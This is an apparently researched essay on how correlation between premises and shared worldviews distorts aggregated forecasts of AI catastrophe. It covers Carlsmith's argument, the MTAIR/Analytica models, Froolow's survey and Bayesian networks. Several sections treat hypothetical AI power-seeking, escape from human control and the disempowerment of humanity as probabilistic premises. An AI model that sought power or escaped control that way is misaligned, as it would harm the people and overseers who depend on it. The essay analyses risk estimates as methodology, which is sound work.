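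AI has already advanced faster than some earlier forecasts predicted. In the 2022 tournament that led to the project, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Vox covered the tournament that September in *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025).

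The Olympiad result slightly favours the experts, whose forecast was closer. But both groups expected slower progress than occurred, so the result is weak evidence about which of them is right about catastrophe. The participants in the collaboration also said that this kind of progress would hardly change their risk estimates. If AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would put it at 20% instead of 24%.

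To find out whether the two groups have changed their views, someone would have to ask the same people again. Their 2023 answers provide a standard for judging any changes. For example, if METR reports the three abilities and the median sceptic's estimate is still 0.1%, the sceptics will have updated less than they said they would.

### When correlation helps

Correlation makes it harder to give each premise a fixed share of a disagreement, but it also makes evidence more useful. In the earlier example, each premise has a 90% chance of being true under the alarming worldview and a 30% chance under the reassuring one. Suppose the pessimist is 90% sure of the alarming worldview and the optimist is 10% sure of it. The pessimist then gives a 48% chance that all six premises are true, and the optimist gives 5%.

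If the first three premises come true, the pessimist's credence in the alarming worldview rises above 99%, and the optimist's rises from 10% to 75%. The pessimist then gives the remaining three premises a 73% chance of all being true, and the optimist gives them a 55% chance. The optimist initially gave each premise a 36% chance, so someone who treated the premises as independent would cube that figure and expect him to give the remaining three a 5% chance.

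These two people can settle most of their disagreement by settling the first three premises, because both accept that the premises are evidence about the worldviews. This evidence only shifts the views of someone who gives the other worldview some chance of being right. An optimist who gave the alarming worldview no chance would still give each remaining premise a 30% chance, however many had already come true.

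If someone's answers come from several unrelated beliefs, as Carlsmith suspected in his dispute with Soares, evidence about one premise will do little to change their answers on the others. It is then safer to consider the premises one at a time, though each premise's share of the gap will still depend on the scale used to measure it.

### Choosing better questions

To find out which of these cases applies, researchers can ask how each person's other answers would change if one premise were true. The collaboration's researchers asked about only one event at a time. The Institute acknowledges that the events are probably correlated. For example, if METR finds evidence that AI seeks power, it is also more likely that AI can write and release new AI software on its own. The Institute also acknowledges that it doesn't know how people would update if several events happened together.

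Thirty-three questions make 528 pairs, too many to ask anyone about, but researchers could ask about the pairs most likely to have a common cause. Suppose a sceptic would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, and would keep it at 1% if AI also began writing its own successors. The second event then adds nothing once she knows about the first. If she would instead raise it to 10% after both events, the two together matter far more than her answer about METR alone suggests.

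Stating exactly what people should suppose would also help. A new law on AI safety might reduce the risk, but its passage could also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to make governments act. Most participants seem to have taken such signs into account. That is right for predicting how their estimates will change, but a government can't use the answers to judge whether the law would help. Researchers would have to ask separately about the law's effect with everything else held fixed.

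To bring people together, researchers need questions on which the two sides make different predictions. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal case. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they agree that the risk is 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so almost all of their disagreement will disappear once they see what happens. They can still disagree this much now because nobody can observe the answer before 2030. Their case is an exception to the Institute's suggestion that if people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer, because they would already disagree less if one existed.

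Questions of this kind can be useful even if neither side would change its risk estimate. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%. Both said the outcome would not change their risk estimates, which were 21% and 0.1%. But a reader who trusts the two groups equally starts with a risk of about 11%. Her estimate should rise to about 19% if the government requires testing, because the concerned group thought that outcome eight times as likely as the sceptics did, and fall to about 4% if it doesn't.

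That calculation exaggerates what one question can show, because it assumes that whoever is right about testing rules is also right about catastrophe. Someone can understand American politics well and AI badly. A series of questions on different subjects would be a better test, particularly if the same group did better on all of them.

Where possible, researchers should test upstream beliefs first, because those beliefs affect the most answers. The podcast study *Why They Disagree* begins to do this by looking for root disagreements. In the collaboration, likely upstream beliefs included how quickly the world tends to change and how far to trust an argument with many steps. Researchers can investigate both without waiting for powerful AI. The Institute proposes checking whether the disagreement over how far to trust theoretical arguments also appears in other debates, and whether people who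 trust such arguments forecast better or worse than others.

If they forecast worse, a reader would have reason to lower her confidence in the concerned group's answers to several premises at once. The concerned group could reply that AI is an exception, because the other debates don't involve anything more intelligent than humans. To test that reply, the two groups would have to agree on some events before 2100 that are more likely if AI is an exception.

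## What correlation means for influence diagrams of AI risk

Crux mapping usually takes claims one at a time, but researchers can also use an influence diagram to show how claims are connected and put numbers on the connections. An influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities or decisions and whose arrows show which nodes bear directly on which others. If every node is an uncertain quantity with its own table of probabilities, the diagram is a Bayesian network. Either kind can include a worldview that affects many premises, but models built from Carlsmith's premises have mostly left it out.

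### What an arrow means, and what a missing arrow means

The parent who worried about a late train and a closed school could draw three nodes, for snow, the train and the school, with arrows from snow to the other two. Suppose she gives snow a 20% chance. If it snows, the train has an 80% chance of being late and the school has a 50% chance of closing. If it doesn't, the train has a 5% chance of being late and the school will certainly open. These five numbers reproduce all her earlier answers: a 20% chance of a late train, a 10% chance of a closed school and an 8% chance of both. When she hears that the train is late, her credence in snow rises from 20% to 80%, which raises her credence in a closed school from 10% to 40%.

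Her diagram has no arrow between the train and the school, which amounts to a claim that once she knows whether it has snowed, learning about the train wouldn't change her estimate for the school. That would be wrong if half the teachers travelled on that train. If she left out the snow as well, she would be claiming that the train and the school are independent, and her estimate for both would return to 2%. Such claims are easy to overlook because nobody has to enter a number for a missing arrow.

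Carlsmith makes each of his six premises conditional on all the earlier ones, so a full diagram of his argument has 15 arrows, one from each premise to every later one. A simpler diagram might have an arrow only from each premise to the next. That would imply that once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, the difficulty of making them safe has no further bearing on whether humanity loses control.

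### MTAIR and the Analytica model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to turn the whole debate about AI risk into an influence diagram. Its members started from Cottier and Shah's map of hypotheses and published their reports in 2021 and 2022. The diagram covers how people might develop human-level AI, how fast it might improve afterwards and how efforts to make it safe might fail. One part covers general beliefs about intelligence, including analogies with human evolution, and has arrows to several other parts. The diagram therefore included some of the general beliefs that make up a worldview, but this early version was mainly conceptual and left most of the probabilities for later.

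In 2023 the project published a smaller model that does calculate a risk. It is built in Analytica, a program for making influence diagrams. Users set a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises with a slider, and the program multiplies the probabilities. They can also load the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers and choose how much weight to give each one.

A separate part of the model, called the outside view, compares the argument with others of the same type. It includes five comparisons, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true and how well people have predicted the effects of new technologies. The user decides how much these should count against the six premises.

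The authors hoped that a shared model would get people to discuss specific assumptions instead of defending a side. They had seen this happen in California, where 22 organisations had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After a model was introduced, 20 of the 22 agreed on a plan, which became state law.

The model represents the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers with a bell curve for each premise, fitted to their answers on the log-odds scale. The program repeatedly draws one value from each of the six curves and multiplies the six values together. In the results, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%.

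The program makes the six draws independently, so a high draw on Alignment Difficulty doesn't make a high draw on Disempowerment more likely, although the reviewers' answers to those two premises rose and fell together. The authors acknowledge that the covariances, which measure this tendency, are "likely not really zero", and say their model does not include them.

Drawing the premises independently probably makes high totals look too rare. Of the nine published reviewers who answered all six premises, two gave answers that multiply to more than 27%, Kokotajlo with 44% and Lifland with 30%. That is 22% of the reviewers, compared with 5% in the model. Nine people are too few to prove much, and the shape of the fitted curves may explain some of the difference. But a high total requires high answers on nearly every premise, and independent draws seldom produce that combination.

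### The covariance term

The Analytica authors give the formula that shows what they left out. For any two uncertain quantities x and y, with E standing for the average:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

The covariance of two sets of answers is calculated by multiplying each person's difference from the average on the first question by their difference from the average on the second, then averaging the results. It is positive if people who are above average on one question tend to be above average on the other.

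Anna, the pessimist, gives every premise 90%, and Tom, the optimist, gives every premise 30%, so their average for each premise is 60%. With two premises, Anna is 30 points above the average on both and Tom is 30 points below it on both, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The formula then gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.45, or 45%, which is the average of Anna's product, 81%, and Tom's, 9%.

With more premises, the formula applies one step at a time. The average of Anna's and Tom's products for the first five premises is 29.6%. Multiplying this by their average answer for the sixth, 60%, gives 17.8%, and the covariance between the five-premise product and the sixth answer adds 8.8 points, for a total of 26.6%. For the nine reviewers who answered all six of Carlsmith's premises, covariance accounts for the whole difference between the average of their products, 11.2%, and the product of their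 average answers, 5.6%.

This covariance matters to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to trust, but a reviewer whose answers are properly conditional can multiply them.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, also relies heavily on independent draws. He entered it in a contest about AI forecasts run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation. He surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Assuming that AGI had arrived, they gave probabilities for six steps to catastrophe. Five of these closely resemble Carlsmith's later premises, and the other is that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.

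Survey respondents' average answers to the six steps multiply to 18.7%. Their direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%. Froolow's headline figure is 1.6%.

He reached it by building 5,000 artificial sets of answers. For each set, he picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

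Most of these sets combine answers from different respondents. If Froolow's method drew from Anna and Tom, there would be 64 equally likely combinations, and only two would contain one person's answers alone. The other 62 would mix a pessimist's answers with an optimist's, and one low answer is enough to make the product low.

He averaged the 5,000 products using the geometric mean of the odds (multiplying all the odds together and taking the 5,000th root), which lowered the figure further because it gives heavy weight to very low estimates. The table separates the two effects. Froolow gave the survey figures in reply to a reader who suggested the comparison.

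| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Tom, answers mixed at random | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Anna and Tom, each person's answers kept together | 2.8% | 26.6% |
| 42 respondents, answers mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| 42 respondents, each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the result from 1.6% to 2.3% on one kind of average, and from 9.6% to 17.3% on the other. Some of the difference may come from respondents who skipped questions. The choice of average matters much more, changing the result by a factor of six or more. Correlation is therefore a problem for the essay, but not the main reason its headline figure is so low.

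### Which average to use

Froolow borrowed his method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when there should apparently be many. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* explains the idea with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there would be 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

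The Analytica paper accepts this reasoning for aliens but rejects it for AI risk. The question about aliens is how likely it is that there are none, so the answer depends on the low end of the distribution. The question about AI is how likely a catastrophe is, and the answer is a single probability, found by averaging over all the uncertainty. Starting from Carlsmith's figures, the paper makes the six inputs more and more uncertain. The median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moves because a few very high results offset the many low ones. The paper calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion.

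The argument about the median is right, but the mean stayed level only because the six inputs were drawn independently. If a person is unsure about all six premises for the same reason, the covariance is positive and greater uncertainty raises the mean. For example, a person who can't decide between Anna's and Tom's views gets a mean of 26.6% instead of 4.7%.

A reader of Froolow's essay used two coins to show why an ordinary average gives the right betting odds. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely. The chance that both coins land heads is either 1% or 49%, so a sensible person would bet as if it were 25%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 9%.

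Froolow replied that both averages are defensible summaries, and that the spread of possible risks matters more than either. Other readers pointed out that the geometric mean has a good record for combining several people's forecasts. But one of its usual defenders recommends the ordinary average for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. So the right choice depends partly on why the respondents disagree. The geometric mean may be reasonable if they are all making noisy guesses about the same thing, but the ordinary average is better if each has a different worldview and at most one of these is right.

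### Froolow's defence

Froolow admits that his method doesn't work if the answers are strongly correlated, and he agreed with a reader that this was the essay's biggest limitation. But he doesn't think the correlation is strong enough to overturn his conclusion. His survey showed more correlation than chance would produce, and more of it was positive than negative, but most of it involved the question about alignment. To see what would happen if some of the steps were really the same, he also merged them, leaving four. This produced somewhat fewer very low results but hardly changed the geometric mean. He estimated that correlation might be lowering his result by about half, which he considered tolerable when people's estimates differ by factors of ten or more.

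The survey results also give him some support. Self-described experts gave an average of 76% to the step in which AI permanently disempowers humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents, but the two averages were within seven points on every other step. If experts and non-experts held different worldviews, we would expect them to disagree on more steps.

His claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is harder to defend. He compares this to buying a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the buyer that houses wired by an electrician named Smith have a 50% chance of fire, and that the others have about 1%. The buyer needs to know more than the average, because they should sell the house if Smith wired it and can relax if he didn't.

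The comparison works because one fact, whether Smith did the wiring, determines which kind of house it is. Froolow's 5,000 products aren't based on any such fact. A product that combines one person's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment doesn't necessarily describe a world we could be living in. To say how likely a low-risk world is, Froolow would need to identify the fact that would make it low-risk and estimate how likely it is to be true.

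### A network with shared causes

Another entry in the same contest did include such facts. Its author, a specialist in modelling complex reasoning, built a Bayesian network of 11 claims and warned that multiplying probabilities along a single chain of premises hides the premises' common causes. For instance, the node for whether a workable AGI design exists has arrows to the nodes for misaligned goals, escape from human control and the power to cause a catastrophe. The node for whether the people using the system understand its weaknesses also has arrows to misaligned goals and escape from human control.

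On the author's figures for 2070, misaligned goals and escape from control each have an overall probability of 44%. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of both, but including their shared causes raises it to 31%.

The same network also shows how much a missing arrow can matter. The author gives a 65% chance that AGI will be feasible and affordable to build by 2070, and the same chance that a workable design will exist. No arrow connects the two, so the network treats them as independent, and the chance of both is only 42%. Progress in AI research would presumably make both more likely, and Carlsmith's 65% for his first premise already covers both. In the network, the chance that someone builds AGI by 2070 is 32%. With the same figures, it would be about 49% if affordable computing and a workable design always arrived together.

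The final result was a 1.7% risk of catastrophe by 2070. The author stated the uncertainty about each input and invited others to change the arrows. But the shared causes in the network are all specific facts about AI systems and their users. The network has no node for a general belief, such as one about how well societies handle danger, that could affect all of these causes at once.

### Adding a worldview node

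The obvious remedy is to add a node for the worldview, with an arrow from it to every premise. In the example with an alarming worldview and a reassuring one, the tables then contain 13 numbers: the 50% chance that the alarming worldview is right, a 90% probability for each of the six premises if it is right, and a 30% probability for each if it isn't. The diagram then gives a 26.6% probability that all six premises are true. When someone marks one premise as true, the program raises the probabilities of the other five.

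The table compares this with the alternatives for six premises that can each be true or false.

| Assumption | Numbers needed | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| The premises are independent. | 6 | One for each premise |
| The premises depend only on a worldview with two possible values. | 13 | One for the worldview and two for each premise |
| The premises can depend on one another in any way. | 63 | One for each of the 64 combinations of true and false, minus one because they must add up to 100% |

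Carlsmith doesn't assume independence, but he needs only six numbers because he asks only about the case where every premise is true. The other 57 would describe what happens when at least one premise is false. Researchers need them to estimate the effect of a new law that makes one premise less likely, or to update the diagram when a premise turns out to be false. Few people could give sensible values for all 63, but 13 is manageable.

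The diagram with a worldview node needs so few numbers because it has no arrows between the premises, which implies that only the worldview connects them. Carlsmith's own figures suggest otherwise, since he would give Alignment Difficulty 40% if there are strong incentives to build APS systems and only 15% if there aren't. Adding an arrow from Incentives to Alignment Difficulty would represent this and bring the count to 15 numbers.

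There can also be more than two worldviews, and the result can depend heavily on how much weight the middle gets. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the alarming worldview is right, a 25% chance that the reassuring one is, and a 50% chance that the truth lies between them, in which case each premise has a 60% chance of being true. Every premise still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all six are true falls from 26.6% to 15.6%. Field's survey of AI experts doesn't show whether they form two camps or are spread evenly, so it is little help in choosing between these figures.

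### Running whole models side by side

Researchers can get a similar result without a worldview node by building a complete model for each worldview and averaging the models' totals, weighted by how likely each worldview is to be right. For the two worldviews in the example, the calculation is the same.

The Analytica paper recommends something like this for the long run. It proposes treating several conflicting models as competing experts, including some in which survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Its program already lets users give some reviewers more weight than others. If the weights apply to the product of each reviewer's answers, the covariance problem disappears because each reviewer's answers stay together, but it returns when a user switches to the fitted curves.

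Separate models have the advantage that they can contain different premises. A model for someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview could leave out APS systems and instead have nodes for how quickly businesses adopt AI and how regulators respond.

But this freedom makes it harder to learn from events. When something happens, the weights should shift towards the models that gave it a higher probability, which is possible only if all the models contain the event. In the Analytica model the user sets the weights by hand, so they stay the same until she changes them.

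### Precedents in nuclear safety and climate opinion

Nuclear engineers have dealt with both main kinds of dependence for decades. The more familiar kind is common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards meant to back each other up. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled nearly all its emergency generators. Engineers include such events in their calculations as separate causes, because multiplying the failure rates of the individual generators would make losing them all look almost impossible.

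The second kind is more like a worldview. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described it in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), and nuclear regulators now call it state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose a plant has two valves of the same type that fail for unrelated reasons. Engineers aren't sure whether valves of this type fail 0.1% or 1.9% of the time, and consider both equally likely. If a program draws a separate failure rate for each valve, the average chance that both fail is 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. But both valves must have the same failure rate, so the right answer is the average of 0.1% squared and 1.9% squared, which is 1.8 in 10,000. With four valves, separate draws would underestimate the chance that all of them fail by a factor of about 6.5.

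The unknown failure rate is like the unobserved worldview. Sampling it separately for each valve is the same mistake that Froolow's model and the Analytica model make by sampling each premise separately. Engineers can correct the mistake with more confidence because they know the valves are identical and can look up how often similar ones have failed. Nobody knows how far Carlsmith's premises share a common cause.

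John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky have already built a belief network with a worldview node to study climate opinion. In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), they told representative samples of Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming, and measured worldview by support for unregulated free markets. In Australia, the information had more effect on free-market supporters than on opponents, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. In the United States, strong free-market supporters became less likely to accept that humans are causing global warming.

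Cook and Lewandowsky's network has arrows from worldview to beliefs about the climate and to trust in climate scientists. The second arrow can explain why some Americans became less convinced of human-caused warming after hearing that scientists agree on it. Someone who thinks climate scientists deliberately mislead the public could take their agreement as a sign that the claim is false. A similar arrow might be useful in a diagram of AI risk, since people with different worldviews may trust different laboratories, forecasters or safety researchers.

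Their approach also suggests how to measure a worldview without using the answers it is supposed to explain. They measured it by asking about free markets, a separate subject from the climate. A survey on AI risk could ask how well governments have handled earlier technologies, and researchers could then check whether the answers predict people's probabilities for Carlsmith's premises.

### Problems with the worldview node

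A diagram with a worldview node still works only if everyone accepts the other nodes. At a workshop on the Analytica model, participants had trouble fitting their scenarios into Carlsmith's premises. In some scenarios AI systems gained power legally or through gradual automation, and a separate stage with a trillion dollars of damage seemed out of place. Participants also noticed that Alignment Difficulty could be true both in a world where careful developers have safe systems that help defend against other people's dangerous ones and in a world where every system is dangerous. The probability of disempowerment could differ greatly between these worlds, but the diagram has only one node for both.

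People may also disagree about what a node means. The participants distinguished APS systems from AGI and from transformative AI, which many researchers define by its effect on the world. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI. Another forecaster, Matthew Barnett, expects AGI first and APS systems later, possibly at the same time as transformative AI. Researchers who use a forecast for one of these as a forecast for another add unstated assumptions about economics and power.

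Another problem is that nobody can observe the node. If "the alarming worldview" just means the view on which the premises are likely to be true, it explains nothing. It needs a definition that doesn't refer to the premises, such as "governments usually restrict a dangerous technology within ten years of the first serious accident". Researchers could look for evidence about that in the history of other technologies. But a definition this specific is unlikely to capture everything people mean by a worldview, so a realistic diagram might need several such nodes. With two of them, each affecting all six premises, the diagram needs 26 numbers instead of 13.

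Existing estimates would also need revision. Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment is an average over the general beliefs he was unsure about after supposing the earlier premises true. If a researcher entered his figures for one worldview and raised them for another, she might count the same update twice. She would have to ask him for new estimates that assume each worldview in turn.

Even with good definitions, the weights may just restate the original dispute. In the example, the total depends almost entirely on the credence in the alarming worldview. The total is 5% if that credence is 10%, 27% if it is 50%, and 48% if it is 90%. A pessimist and an optimist using the diagram would each enter their own credence and get back roughly the risk they started with.

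This would still be some progress if they accepted the other 12 numbers. They would then know that they disagreed about one question, and they would have agreed in advance how much each premise should change their minds if it came true. But the optimist might reject some of those numbers, for example by thinking that humanity has a good chance of keeping control even in a world where governments respond badly to danger. They would then disagree about the premises' tables as well as the worldview node, and one number would no longer summarise their disagreement.

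### Extracting diagrams from texts

Building such diagrams by hand takes a long time, and comparing worldviews requires several of them. Meyer's master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), follows on from MTAIR and proposes using language models to do much of the work. A language model first identifies the claims in a text and the connections between them, then adds the probabilities, which turns the result into a Bayesian network. Meyer applies the process to Carlsmith's report and considers correlation as one of the objections to his approach.

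If the process is reliable, researchers could extract one diagram from Carlsmith's report, another from Soares's comments and a third from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, then run all three and compare them. The comparison would show whether the writers disagree about the numbers, the arrows or the nodes.

Missing arrows would be a particular difficulty, because writers rarely say that two of their claims are unconnected and often don't state the general beliefs behind their answers. If a language model includes only the connections it finds in the text, it will leave out many arrows, and the network will treat those claims as independent even if the writer never thought they were. If it fills in the gaps, it may add connections that the writer would reject. The safest check is to ask the writer about each missing arrow, which is practical for a short argument, since six premises make only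 15 pairs.
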